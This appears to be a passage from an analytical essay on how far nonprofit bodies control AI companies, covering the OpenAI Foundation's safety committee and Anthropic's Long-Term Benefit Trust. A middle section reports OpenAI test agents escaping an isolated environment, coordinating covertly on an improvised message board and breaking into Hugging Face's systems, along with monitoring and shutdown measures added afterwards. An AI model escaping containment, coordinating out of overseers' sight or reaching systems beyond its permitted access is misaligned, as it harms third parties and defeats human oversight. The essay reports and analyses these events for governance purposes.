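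4. What does using its power cost? It cost the foundation the goodwill of some investors and its reputation for keeping out of the company's affairs. It did not endanger the company, so the threat to do it again is believable.

5. Who can take the power away? No other shareholder can. The foundation's own directors could give up control in the circumstances their articles allow, with the authority's consent.

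6. Who outside will enforce it? The Danish foundation authority can demand a meeting of the foundation's board, and it must approve any surrender of control. This protects the foundation's power better than it protects the public, because a foundation that puts the company's business first is following its articles.

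## The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee since October 2025

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit above OpenAI's business, can replace the company's directors, much as the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of Novo Nordisk's in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop the release of an AI model. The nonprofit would have lost both powers under a plan that OpenAI announced in December 2024. The business was to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) that ran itself, while the nonprofit did charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have kept only the rights of a minority shareholder, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the plan.

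### How nonprofit control survived

Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, began a review on 9 October 2024, when she learned that OpenAI wanted to convert. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents its beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser and worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where the nonprofit holds its assets. After the two officials pressed OpenAI, it announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

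OpenAI's restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not object, but each first obtained commitments from OpenAI. The commitments to California are in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that OpenAI and the California Attorney General's Office both signed, and those to Delaware are largely the same.

The nonprofit still gave up a good deal. Its directors used to govern the whole business and had to put the mission first in every decision. The nonprofit also had the right to govern AGI, which Microsoft's licence did not cover, and a claim on all profits above the investors' cap. The cap and the limit on Microsoft's licence are now gone. In return, the Foundation received ordinary shares amounting to 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it also has a warrant entitling it to more shares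 if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The Foundation's control depends on its Class N shares in OpenAI, which nobody else holds. As long as it has them, only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Other shareholders can remove directors too, as Not For Private Gain pointed out, but they need two thirds of the votes and cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

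This second route is narrow. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, and employees and other investors held 47%. If every ordinary share counts equally in such a vote, these shareholders would have needed about nine tenths of their combined shares to reach two thirds of the total, and could not have done so without Microsoft. The Foundation could not have blocked them with its 26% alone, but it would have chosen the replacement for any director they removed.

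The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its public benefit purpose or its corporate governance guidelines
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that can vote for directors, apart from some Class B shares
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N shares in particular

The Foundation must in turn notify the California attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a new purpose for the company or a material cut in the Foundation's Class N rights. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to study the proposal. xAI dropped its public purpose without an announcement, which OpenAI could not do without breaking its agreement. The attorney general cannot veto a change, so he would have to go to court to stop one he disliked.

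On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders "or any other interest". Directors of a PBC ordinarily have to balance the two. A director who votes to hold back a profitable model is therefore following the charter. The rule is harder to enforce against a director who votes to release one. That director could honestly believe that revenue serves the mission, because it pays for safety research or keeps OpenAI ahead of a less careful rival, and it would be hard to prove that the real motive was the share price.

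The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, so the company's directors cannot abolish it. It is responsible for overseeing safety practices in developing and deploying models, and a contract with the company is supposed to give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. It can require precautions, up to halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all meetings of its board and receives the information its directors receive.

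The memorandum also requires the company to provide, without charge, the staff, technology and other support that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Within a year, at least one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the Foundation's board. A San Francisco court settles disputes about the memorandum, which neither side can end alone.

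### Who has to act to stop a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, sets out the internal steps before a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, judges what safeguards a model needs and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership, headed by chief executive Sam Altman, can approve or reject it. The safety committee then oversees the decision.

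The advisers cannot stop a model's release, because the leadership can overrule them, but Altman can stop it by not approving it. It is less clear what the committee has to do to stop one. If its approval right works as the name suggests, the committee can stop a release by doing nothing, because OpenAI needs its agreement first. If it has only the power to halt, the model is released unless the committee acts in time.

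The difference between an approval right and a power to halt matters a great deal for part-time directors. Managers who need approval have to bring evidence and persuade the committee, as in Aghion and Tirole's case of projects that could do harm, whereas a committee with only a power to halt has to find the problem itself.

In practice, the committee's role seems closer to approval. Kolter has spoken under oath of a "final review" of models. Сизов (2026) wrote in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models. But OpenAI has not published the contract with the company or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

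If the managers released a model that the committee had refused, the committee could ask the Foundation's board to replace the company's directors, and the new directors could dismiss Altman. Dismissing him failed in November 2023, when staff and Microsoft made the directors take him back. A better route would be for the attorney general to seek a court order. A court can order a company to withdraw a product, but it cannot make hundreds of employees work for a chief executive they do not want. The committee's approval right may therefore be easier to defend than the board's right to choose who runs OpenAI, provided that the contract is as strong as the memorandum requires.

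### The committee's record on releases

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. On 12 May 2026 Kolter testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said its frequent requests for more information or data before its final review had also delayed models, and that it had met no pushback (trial transcript, quoted in Not For Private Gain, 2026).

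OpenAI apparently released some models later than it otherwise would have, which is more than Google's external council or Facebook's user votes achieved. The committee's requests for data are probably the most encouraging sign, because a committee that merely approved what it was given would have little reason to make them.

It is hard to tell from the delays how much control the committee really has. Neither OpenAI nor Kolter has publicly explained which models were late, by how long, or what the committee was worried about. The absence of pushback could mean that the managers accept the committee's authority even when its decisions hurt them, or that the delays were short and did them little harm. In the second case, the delays do not pass Dahl's test, which requires a real disagreement. Kolter was also testifying in a case where evidence of an active committee helped OpenAI's defence.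 There is no public example of the committee refusing a release that the managers badly wanted and holding to that refusal.

The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May, six days after Kolter's testimony, and the new structure stayed in place. Other private citizens are unlikely to bring such a case now that a co-founder with Musk's money has lost one. In practice, this leaves the two attorneys general to enforce the nonprofit's mission.

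### What the committee knew in July 2026

In July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models escaped from the isolated environment in which staff were testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee's strongest power, to halt a release, could not by itself stop a test, so the committee's influence depended on what it knew about tests inside the company.

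Employees saw a good deal before the attack:

- From 12 May, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages on an improvised message board. An OpenAI team noticed in May but did not understand what it meant.
- On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

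Not For Private Gain assembled this sequence from OpenAI's report and press coverage. OpenAI learned that its models were responsible for the attack only after Hugging Face had made it public, about a week later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported, from OpenAI's technical account, that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

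Two employees had raised concerns earlier still, according to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). They emailed top executives because they thought nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no new security measures followed.

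There is no public evidence that any of this reached the committee before the attack. The first clear sign of its involvement was a statement that Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July, in which OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents by September, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views.

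The committee may have known more than has been made public. If it did not, the memorandum helps to explain why. Kolter is entitled only to the information that managers give the company's board, so warnings that stop at the executives never reach him. OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter in 2022, and the new rules do not prevent a similar failure. Requiring staff to report every serious loss of control directly to the committee would close this gap.

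### The pauses of August and September

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results, for two weeks on models meant for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. In September it again paused training its latest models, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

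Both pauses must have hurt OpenAI's business, since it competes with Anthropic and Google, so somebody there was evidently willing to put safety ahead of speed for a while. It is unclear who made the decision. OpenAI announced the August pause as its own step, after concluding that its forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Its framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the highest risk level, Critical, so the managers had their own reason to stop. The committee may have ordered the pause, asked for it, or heard about it afterwards.

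If the managers decided alone, the pauses are weak evidence of how much power the committee has. Managers who can pause training on their own can also resume it, and OpenAI has not explained who approved the restart on 28 August. The managers may have acted because they expected the committee to demand a pause (a case of anticipated reactions), but nobody has produced minutes or testimony showing this. They also had reason to fear regulators, customers and a second attack.

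The committee's part in the release of Astra is somewhat clearer. OpenAI had said it would update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, because the existing text contained no safeguards for such models. When it released Astra in early September, it was treating the model as Critical in cyber operations but had not published the update. If the committee has the final say, it must have agreed to the release, presumably because it was satisfied with OpenAI's precautions. It has not explained its decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether it pressed for stronger precautions.

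### The safety rules of November

OpenAI then began to write down how it would prevent a repetition. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the second pause, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's stated aspiration was for these documents to be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

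OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November with rules for three stages: research, staff use and public release. Training now takes place offline, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A training job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, and a central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

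Unlike the power to halt a release, these rules cover the stage at which the July incident happened. They also provide a technical means of stopping the work, which most boards lack. It is unclear who may give the order to stop. If only managers can, the 35 seconds make the company safer but give the committee no more power. If Kolter or a member of his committee could also give it, the Foundation would have a real way to stop research. OpenAI wrote the rules and can rewrite them, though the committee might be able to object.

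### Nine directors on both boards

Not For Private Gain published a report on the restructuring's first year in September 2026. Its main criticism was that the Foundation did not seem to be overseeing the company as closely as the agreements intended, and might lack the staff and access to do so. It listed the overlap between the two boards as one warning sign. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman and the chair, Bret Taylor, also sit on the company's board. In Hansmann and Thomsen's terms, there is very little managerial distance, because most of the directors who should judge whether the company's board has neglected safety would be judging themselves. If Kolter and the other director who serves only the Foundation wanted to replace the company's board, they would need four more votes for a majority, all from people who sit on it.

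OpenAI says it shares the directors to avoid "fragmented governance" and to ensure that mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, since OpenAI's outside directors knew too little about the company in 2023, and directors who attend the company's meetings should know more. In 2023, three of the six directors were also employees, and now only Altman is. The overlap makes a public fight between the two boards less likely, but partly by removing the body that could have started one.

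Many of the directors also have business with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six with commercial ties to the company or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo's Quora is a large customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that buy from OpenAI. The company's own board decides which of its members count as independent, and directors who are not employees can qualify even if they are customers. A director whose other company uses OpenAI's models has a reason to want the next one released soon, though none of these ties means that a director would vote badly on safety.

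Members of both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so a company employee helps teach directors when they should put the company's interests second.

### Christiano's appointment

On 9 September Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. While at OpenAI, he helped invent a standard method of training language models from human feedback. He left in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether a model could threaten the people who made it. He does not sit on the company's board.

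In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make this risk acceptable. He wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour they could verify.

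The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page from October 2026, calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum, made at the last minute. The criticism of the timing is a little unfair, since he joined about seven weeks before the deadline, but "bare minimum" is closer to the truth. The California memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board, and in 2025 OpenAI wrote that a second Foundation director would "transition" to that role. This suggests that somebody already on both boards would leave the company's board. OpenAI added a newcomer instead, and all the directors with two seats kept both. Delaware's version calls only for two directors who are not on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment meets that requirement.

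His arrival should still make the committee better at its work, because he can read a safety evaluation without relying on the managers to interpret it, and he would be hard to remove quietly. But his appointment is limited evidence of the Foundation's independence. OpenAI faced intense criticism over the July incident, its managers gained from having a well-known critic on the board, and nobody has suggested that they opposed him. The evidence would be stronger if the board had chosen him against Altman's wishes when OpenAI was under less criticism.

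### Staff and scope

Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone was employed to help the committee oversee the company. The Foundation hired its first full-time staff in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the hires it has announced work on grants and general operations. The Foundation had no chief executive in September. Taylor told the jury in Musk v. Altman that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

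Taylor's answer is defensible if he meant that safety research takes place in the company, as it surely must. But he also described a nonprofit that does almost no oversight, although oversight is its main remaining power over OpenAI. The memorandum allows the committee to borrow experts from the company, but those experts answer to the managers whose work they are checking, much as Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati did when they informed the board in 2023.

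If the safety committee lacks staff, the Foundation cannot blame the company, because the Foundation's own board settles disagreements about resources and the Foundation holds a stake in OpenAI worth well over $100 billion. In that case, the directors have not asked for help or do not think it necessary. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, by contrast, can draw on Novo Holdings' staff.

The critics also object that nobody outside OpenAI knows what "safety and security" covers. The phrase determines where the mission comes first and where the company needs the committee's approval. A narrow reading would include only the release of new models, while a wide one would add internal testing and use, and perhaps OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If the company decides in practice which matters count, it also decides when the committee has authority. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the contract,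 with any sensitive parts removed.

OpenAI has responded more clearly to another complaint, that it has been weakening its written commitments. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the critics called a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new document mostly covers models that customers can use, and California can fine OpenAI for breaking it. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's safety work and itself as applying parts of that framework to legal requirements. Both the critics' description and OpenAI's can be accurate. In that case, regulators cannot enforce most of the commitments that go further than the law, which leaves them to the committee.

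### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the company and the Foundation over the July incident. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office accuses them of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public. OpenAI had told his investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, penalties of $2,500 per violation, and any profits from the practices at issue.

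These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the suit's account. Its spokesman said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. Anthropic's and Meta's models also broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

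The suit nevertheless shows that an attorney general would do more than issue statements, which was uncertain in 2025. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his office had secured the priority of safety, and a year later he was in court over it.

Bonta sued under consumer protection and public nuisance law, which apply to any business, instead of enforcing the memorandum or charity law. A judge could therefore order OpenAI to test its models more carefully without deciding whether the committee had done its job. The complaint also suggests that the memorandum has not given him much information. The memorandum provides for quarterly meetings with senior managers and timely information about operations, yet Bonta had to serve a subpoena on 30 September, and he accuses OpenAI of withholding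 details of most incidents even after that.

### The annual report and the stock listing

The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain found none in September, before the first year had ended. No report seems to have appeared by early December, more than a month after the anniversary. Since the memorandum sets no exact date, OpenAI could argue that the report is not yet late. A report would be useful mainly if it explained what the committee had reviewed, delayed and refused, rather than only listing grants.

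OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Its finance chief told employees in August that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

A listing would not in itself end the Foundation's control. New shareholders would get ordinary shares, and the Foundation would keep its Class N shares and the right to appoint directors, however small its stake became. Changing this would require the Foundation's approval and 21 days' notice to the attorney general. But the Foundation's stake would shrink, making it easier for other shareholders to reach the two thirds they need to remove a director, though they still could not choose a successor. An investment round in March 2026 may already have reduced the stake from 26%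 to about 22%.

The greater risk is that the Foundation's board gives up some of its rights voluntarily. Underwriters or large investors might say that the shares would sell for more without a nonprofit able to replace the company's board. Eleven directors would decide, nine of whom would also be responsible for the success of the sale. They could reasonably argue that a higher price would give the Foundation more money for its charitable work. The critics have asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will survive the listing. The final prospectus should settle the matter, because it will have to describe both to investors.

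A stock market listing would also make it far easier for shareholders to sue over the directors' balancing duty. At the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the stake needed to sue would fall from about $17 billion to $2 million. Some of those who sue might well want the directors to give more weight to profit.

### The six questions for the Foundation and its committee

1. Who selects the body? The Foundation's directors appoint the company's, and no investor or employee elects them. Nine of the eleven sit on both boards, and a majority have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

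2. What does it know? The committee's chair receives what managers give the company's board. There is no evidence that the warnings of May to July 2026 reached him. Christiano can judge technical evidence himself, but the committee has no known staff of its own.

3. What can it do alone? The committee can hold back a release and require precautions. It is unclear whether it can stop a training run. The Foundation's board can replace every director of the company by a vote.

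4. What does using its power cost? Delaying a model has apparently cost the committee little so far. Replacing the company's leaders could set off another revolt by staff and investors, and would also reduce the value of the shares that pay for the Foundation's charitable work.

5. Who can take the power away? Only the Foundation can give up its Class N shares. Its board can also narrow the committee's authority, after warning the California attorney general. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in a year.

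6. Who outside will enforce it? The attorneys general of California and Delaware can, and California has shown that it will sue OpenAI. Neither has yet asked a court to enforce the committee's powers.

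## Anthropic's trust, founders' share and employee vote

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and no trustee is a director. By contrast, nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board they are supposed to oversee. But since Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, seven of its founders have controlled the elections for the other three seats. A committee that includes one of these founders can also ask employees to reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats. The trust therefore elects a majority of the board but might not be able to use that majority in a serious dispute.

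### Why Anthropic set up the trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In 2023, Anthropic argued that this status was not enough. The status lets directors consider the public's interests, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them, so directors have little reason to put anyone else first. Anthropic expected AI to affect the general public a great deal, for better and worse, and the public, unlike customers and suppliers, cannot bargain with a company over how it affects them.

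In 2023 Anthropic amended its charter to add Class T shares and gave them all to a new purpose trust, which had five trustees and no financial interest in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the arrangement as the company's outside lawyers, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or as the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026.

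Anthropic intended the trust for rare, extreme cases and did not expect it to interfere in everyday business. One example was giving the company's leaders a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market above everything else. By this account, the trust's purpose covers disputes over releasing a dangerous model.

Anthropic also called the trust an experiment and kept a way to undo it. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would grow as those powers grew. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. This criticism was fair at the time, because a trust that 60% of shareholders can overrule is much weaker than one that takes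 95% to overrule, and outsiders did not know how large a supermajority Anthropic required.

### Five classes of shares

In September 2026, Anthropic was asking its shareholders to give chief executive Dario Amodei and six other founders voting control over most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic described the resulting structure in its *Form S-1* (2026), the draft prospectus filed on 26 October.

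| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
| A | The public and other investors, including the founders | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
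| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many new shares Anthropic issues. A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote it, so four people can determine the result of any general vote. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

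The seven founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. The group does not include Ben Mann, whom Anthropic also describes as a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

Each of the seven also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company, so they would bear about a tenth of the financial cost of a bad decision while casting more than half of the general votes. They have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce their economic stake to about 2% without changing their voting control.

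Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest outside investors, held 14.6% and 13.4% of its stock after the listing, all of it in Class N shares, which carry no vote at Anthropic. Microsoft, by contrast, can join other shareholders in removing a few of OpenAI's directors.

Anthropic also put about 5% of its shares, again Class N, into a fund for charitable giving and other public benefits. The fund is separate from the trust and carries no voting rights.

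The founders and the trust can each block a sale of the company, because a sale needs the approval of both the board, where the trust elects the majority, and the shareholders, among whom the founders have 50.1%. This probably protects Anthropic's mission better than anything else in the structure. Anthropic's directors could refuse even a very high offer. By contrast, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told ABC News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026) that Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's very high offer, even if they distrusted him.

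### If the trust wanted to stop a release

A dispute over a model is harder for the trust to handle than a takeover bid, because managers can release a model unless someone stops them. For example, the trustees might think a model is too dangerous when managers plan to release it in a month.

The trustees cannot forbid the release themselves. Anthropic's October filing gave the trust no authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) noted. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, said the trust could block important decisions under rules Anthropic had not disclosed.

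The charter in force that autumn suggests that the trust had a weaker right. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, found only a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trust time to act through the directors it elects. It is unclear whether selling access to a new model would require notice.

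So the trustees would turn to their four directors. Together these directors hold four of the board's seven votes, so they can order the managers to hold the model back and dismiss Dario Amodei if he refuses. But all four would have to agree, since the founders can fill the other three seats with people who support the release. In late October those seats were held by Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital.

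The directors the trust elects do not have to follow the trustees' wishes. They must use their own judgment about what is best for the company and its mission, and they hear the managers' arguments at every meeting.

If one of the four supports the release, the trustees can replace that director, and for three of the seats they apparently need nobody's agreement. The fourth is a "designated" seat. If the trust nominates someone for it, or tries to remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report on the October filing. Zinner, who worked from the final prospectus of November, confirms that one of the trust's seats needs an additional approval.

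Anthropic is exempt from Nasdaq's rule that independent directors choose the nominees because, like SpaceX, it is a "controlled company". It has that status because the trust controls the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried a Reuters report. The trust's majority therefore allows Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's top managers, to sit on the nominating committee, which can refuse the trust's choice.

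If the committee refused, employees would vote, using Class E shares that the founders do not have. The vote could go either way. Employees know the models better than the trustees do, and some may be as worried as the trustees. But they may also own stock, work for the managers whose plan is in dispute, and want the product they built to reach customers.

The voting rules would matter greatly. A secret ballot would make it easier for employees to side with the trust, whereas in 2023 OpenAI's employees signed a letter that their colleagues could read. It would also matter who explains the dispute to staff and what happens if few of them vote, because a default can decide the result, as it did under Facebook's turnout rule.

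If the employees backed the committee, the unwilling director would keep the seat, and the release would have four votes for and three against. If the seat was empty and stayed empty, the vote could be three to three. In early October, loops described a charter under which the chief executive broke ties as long as he was a director without a conflict of interest. If that rule still applied after the listing, Dario Amodei could break a tie over his own plan.

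The designated director has only one vote in seven, but if the founders' three directors vote together and the trust's other three do too, this director's Banzhaf index of voting power is one third, the same as each group's.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. That is true for the designated seat, but the founders cannot choose a director for that seat or remove one who already holds it, so the check mostly protects whoever holds the seat when a dispute begins. If the trustees filled the seat at a calm time with someone willing to stop a release, the founders would have to object before any dispute over a release had begun. The trust's best chance of winning such a dispute is therefore to prepare well in advance, since starting to look for new directors only a month before the release would probably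 be too late.

### If the board said no

If all four directors instead voted to hold the model back, Anthropic could probably afford a delay of several months. Zinner reports that the company kept about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale of shares alongside it, while about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the year after 30 September. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had no comparable reserve. But Anthropic's commitments total roughly $900 billion over a longer period, nearly all of it for computing. It could not meet them without substantial future revenue, so it would struggle to pay for a long pause.

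Anthropic's suppliers cannot vote on such a decision, but they have rights under their contracts. Google, for example, has promised another $10 billion of financing on certain conditions, and other suppliers' contracts set out what happens if Anthropic does not pay rent. Zinner points out that the existence of these rights is not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

Dismissing Dario Amodei would be much riskier. The founders would still elect three directors, and Anthropic's staff could threaten to resign, as OpenAI's did in 2023. The employees' formal vote on one board seat would not prevent this and might help them organise, since a campaign before the vote would show the managers how many employees supported them.

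A vote is still a better way to settle such a dispute than a mass resignation letter. Employees could disagree with the managers without quitting, and only one director's seat would be at stake, rather than the company's survival. If the trust won, it would be in a much stronger position than OpenAI's directors were, because it could show that the staff had supported its choice. Critics of the employee vote tend to overlook that it could strengthen the trust against the founders in this way.

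### How the trust could end

The trust's share has no expiry date. According to 凤凰网, the trust will continue after the founders' control ends, until either 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end the trust or it withdraws with the board's approval. That account dates from October, three weeks before the listing, so the final terms may differ. It is also unclear from the account whether shareholders could hold the 85% vote while the Class F share still exists.

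If they could, the founders would have a near-veto. If the 85% is a share of the general vote, reaching it would take the founders' 50.1% plus another 34.9%, or 70% of all Class A votes, so no vote could pass without them. If the 85% counts only Class A shares, the founders' holding of roughly a seventh of that class would nearly be enough to block a vote, and almost every other shareholder would have to vote in favour. In the Class A case, the founders would lose that protection after giving away most of their stock.

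Low turnout would protect the trust further if the threshold counts all shares, including unvoted ones. Outside investors are therefore unlikely to abolish the trust on their own.

The trust is more exposed to gradual change by agreement. Morley and colleagues explained that once the trust could elect a majority of the board, a material change to its rights needed a shareholder supermajority or the consent of both trustees and shareholders. When loops described the charter in early October, it contained no way for other shareholders to override the trust's choices, so the employee vote on the designated seat was probably new. If it was, the trustees most likely agreed to it, perhaps for good reasons, such as wanting the staff to accept the trust's majority. But they would also have accepted a limit on their fourth seat in the same year they gained the right to fill it.

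### The trustees and the empty seats

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, another nonprofit; and Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and notify the nominating committee in advance. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

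Shah, the chair, is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. In October 2026 the other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Unlike Christiano, none of the four became known for work in AI safety. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee, Anthropic quoted Shah as saying that the trust needed leaders who understood geopolitical competition.

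Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The change may not be a loss, because trustees mainly choose directors, and experience of large institutions helps with that. Stubbs can also judge technical evidence. But trustees who cannot assess a model's dangers themselves will depend more on Anthropic's account, and the trust exists mainly for cases where that account may be wrong.

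Cuéllar left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nobody has suggested that he did anything improper as a trustee. Still, a trustee who might later want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even if he owns none of its stock. A rule barring trustees from working for Anthropic for some years after they leave would remove the problem.

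His departure left a vacancy that was still open when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The trust was slower to fill its seats on the company's board. It appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on 14 April 2026. Another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned on 22 May, and the trust had not replaced him by late October. The trust gained the right to a board majority in February, but its appointees therefore held an actual majority for at most 38 days before the end of October.

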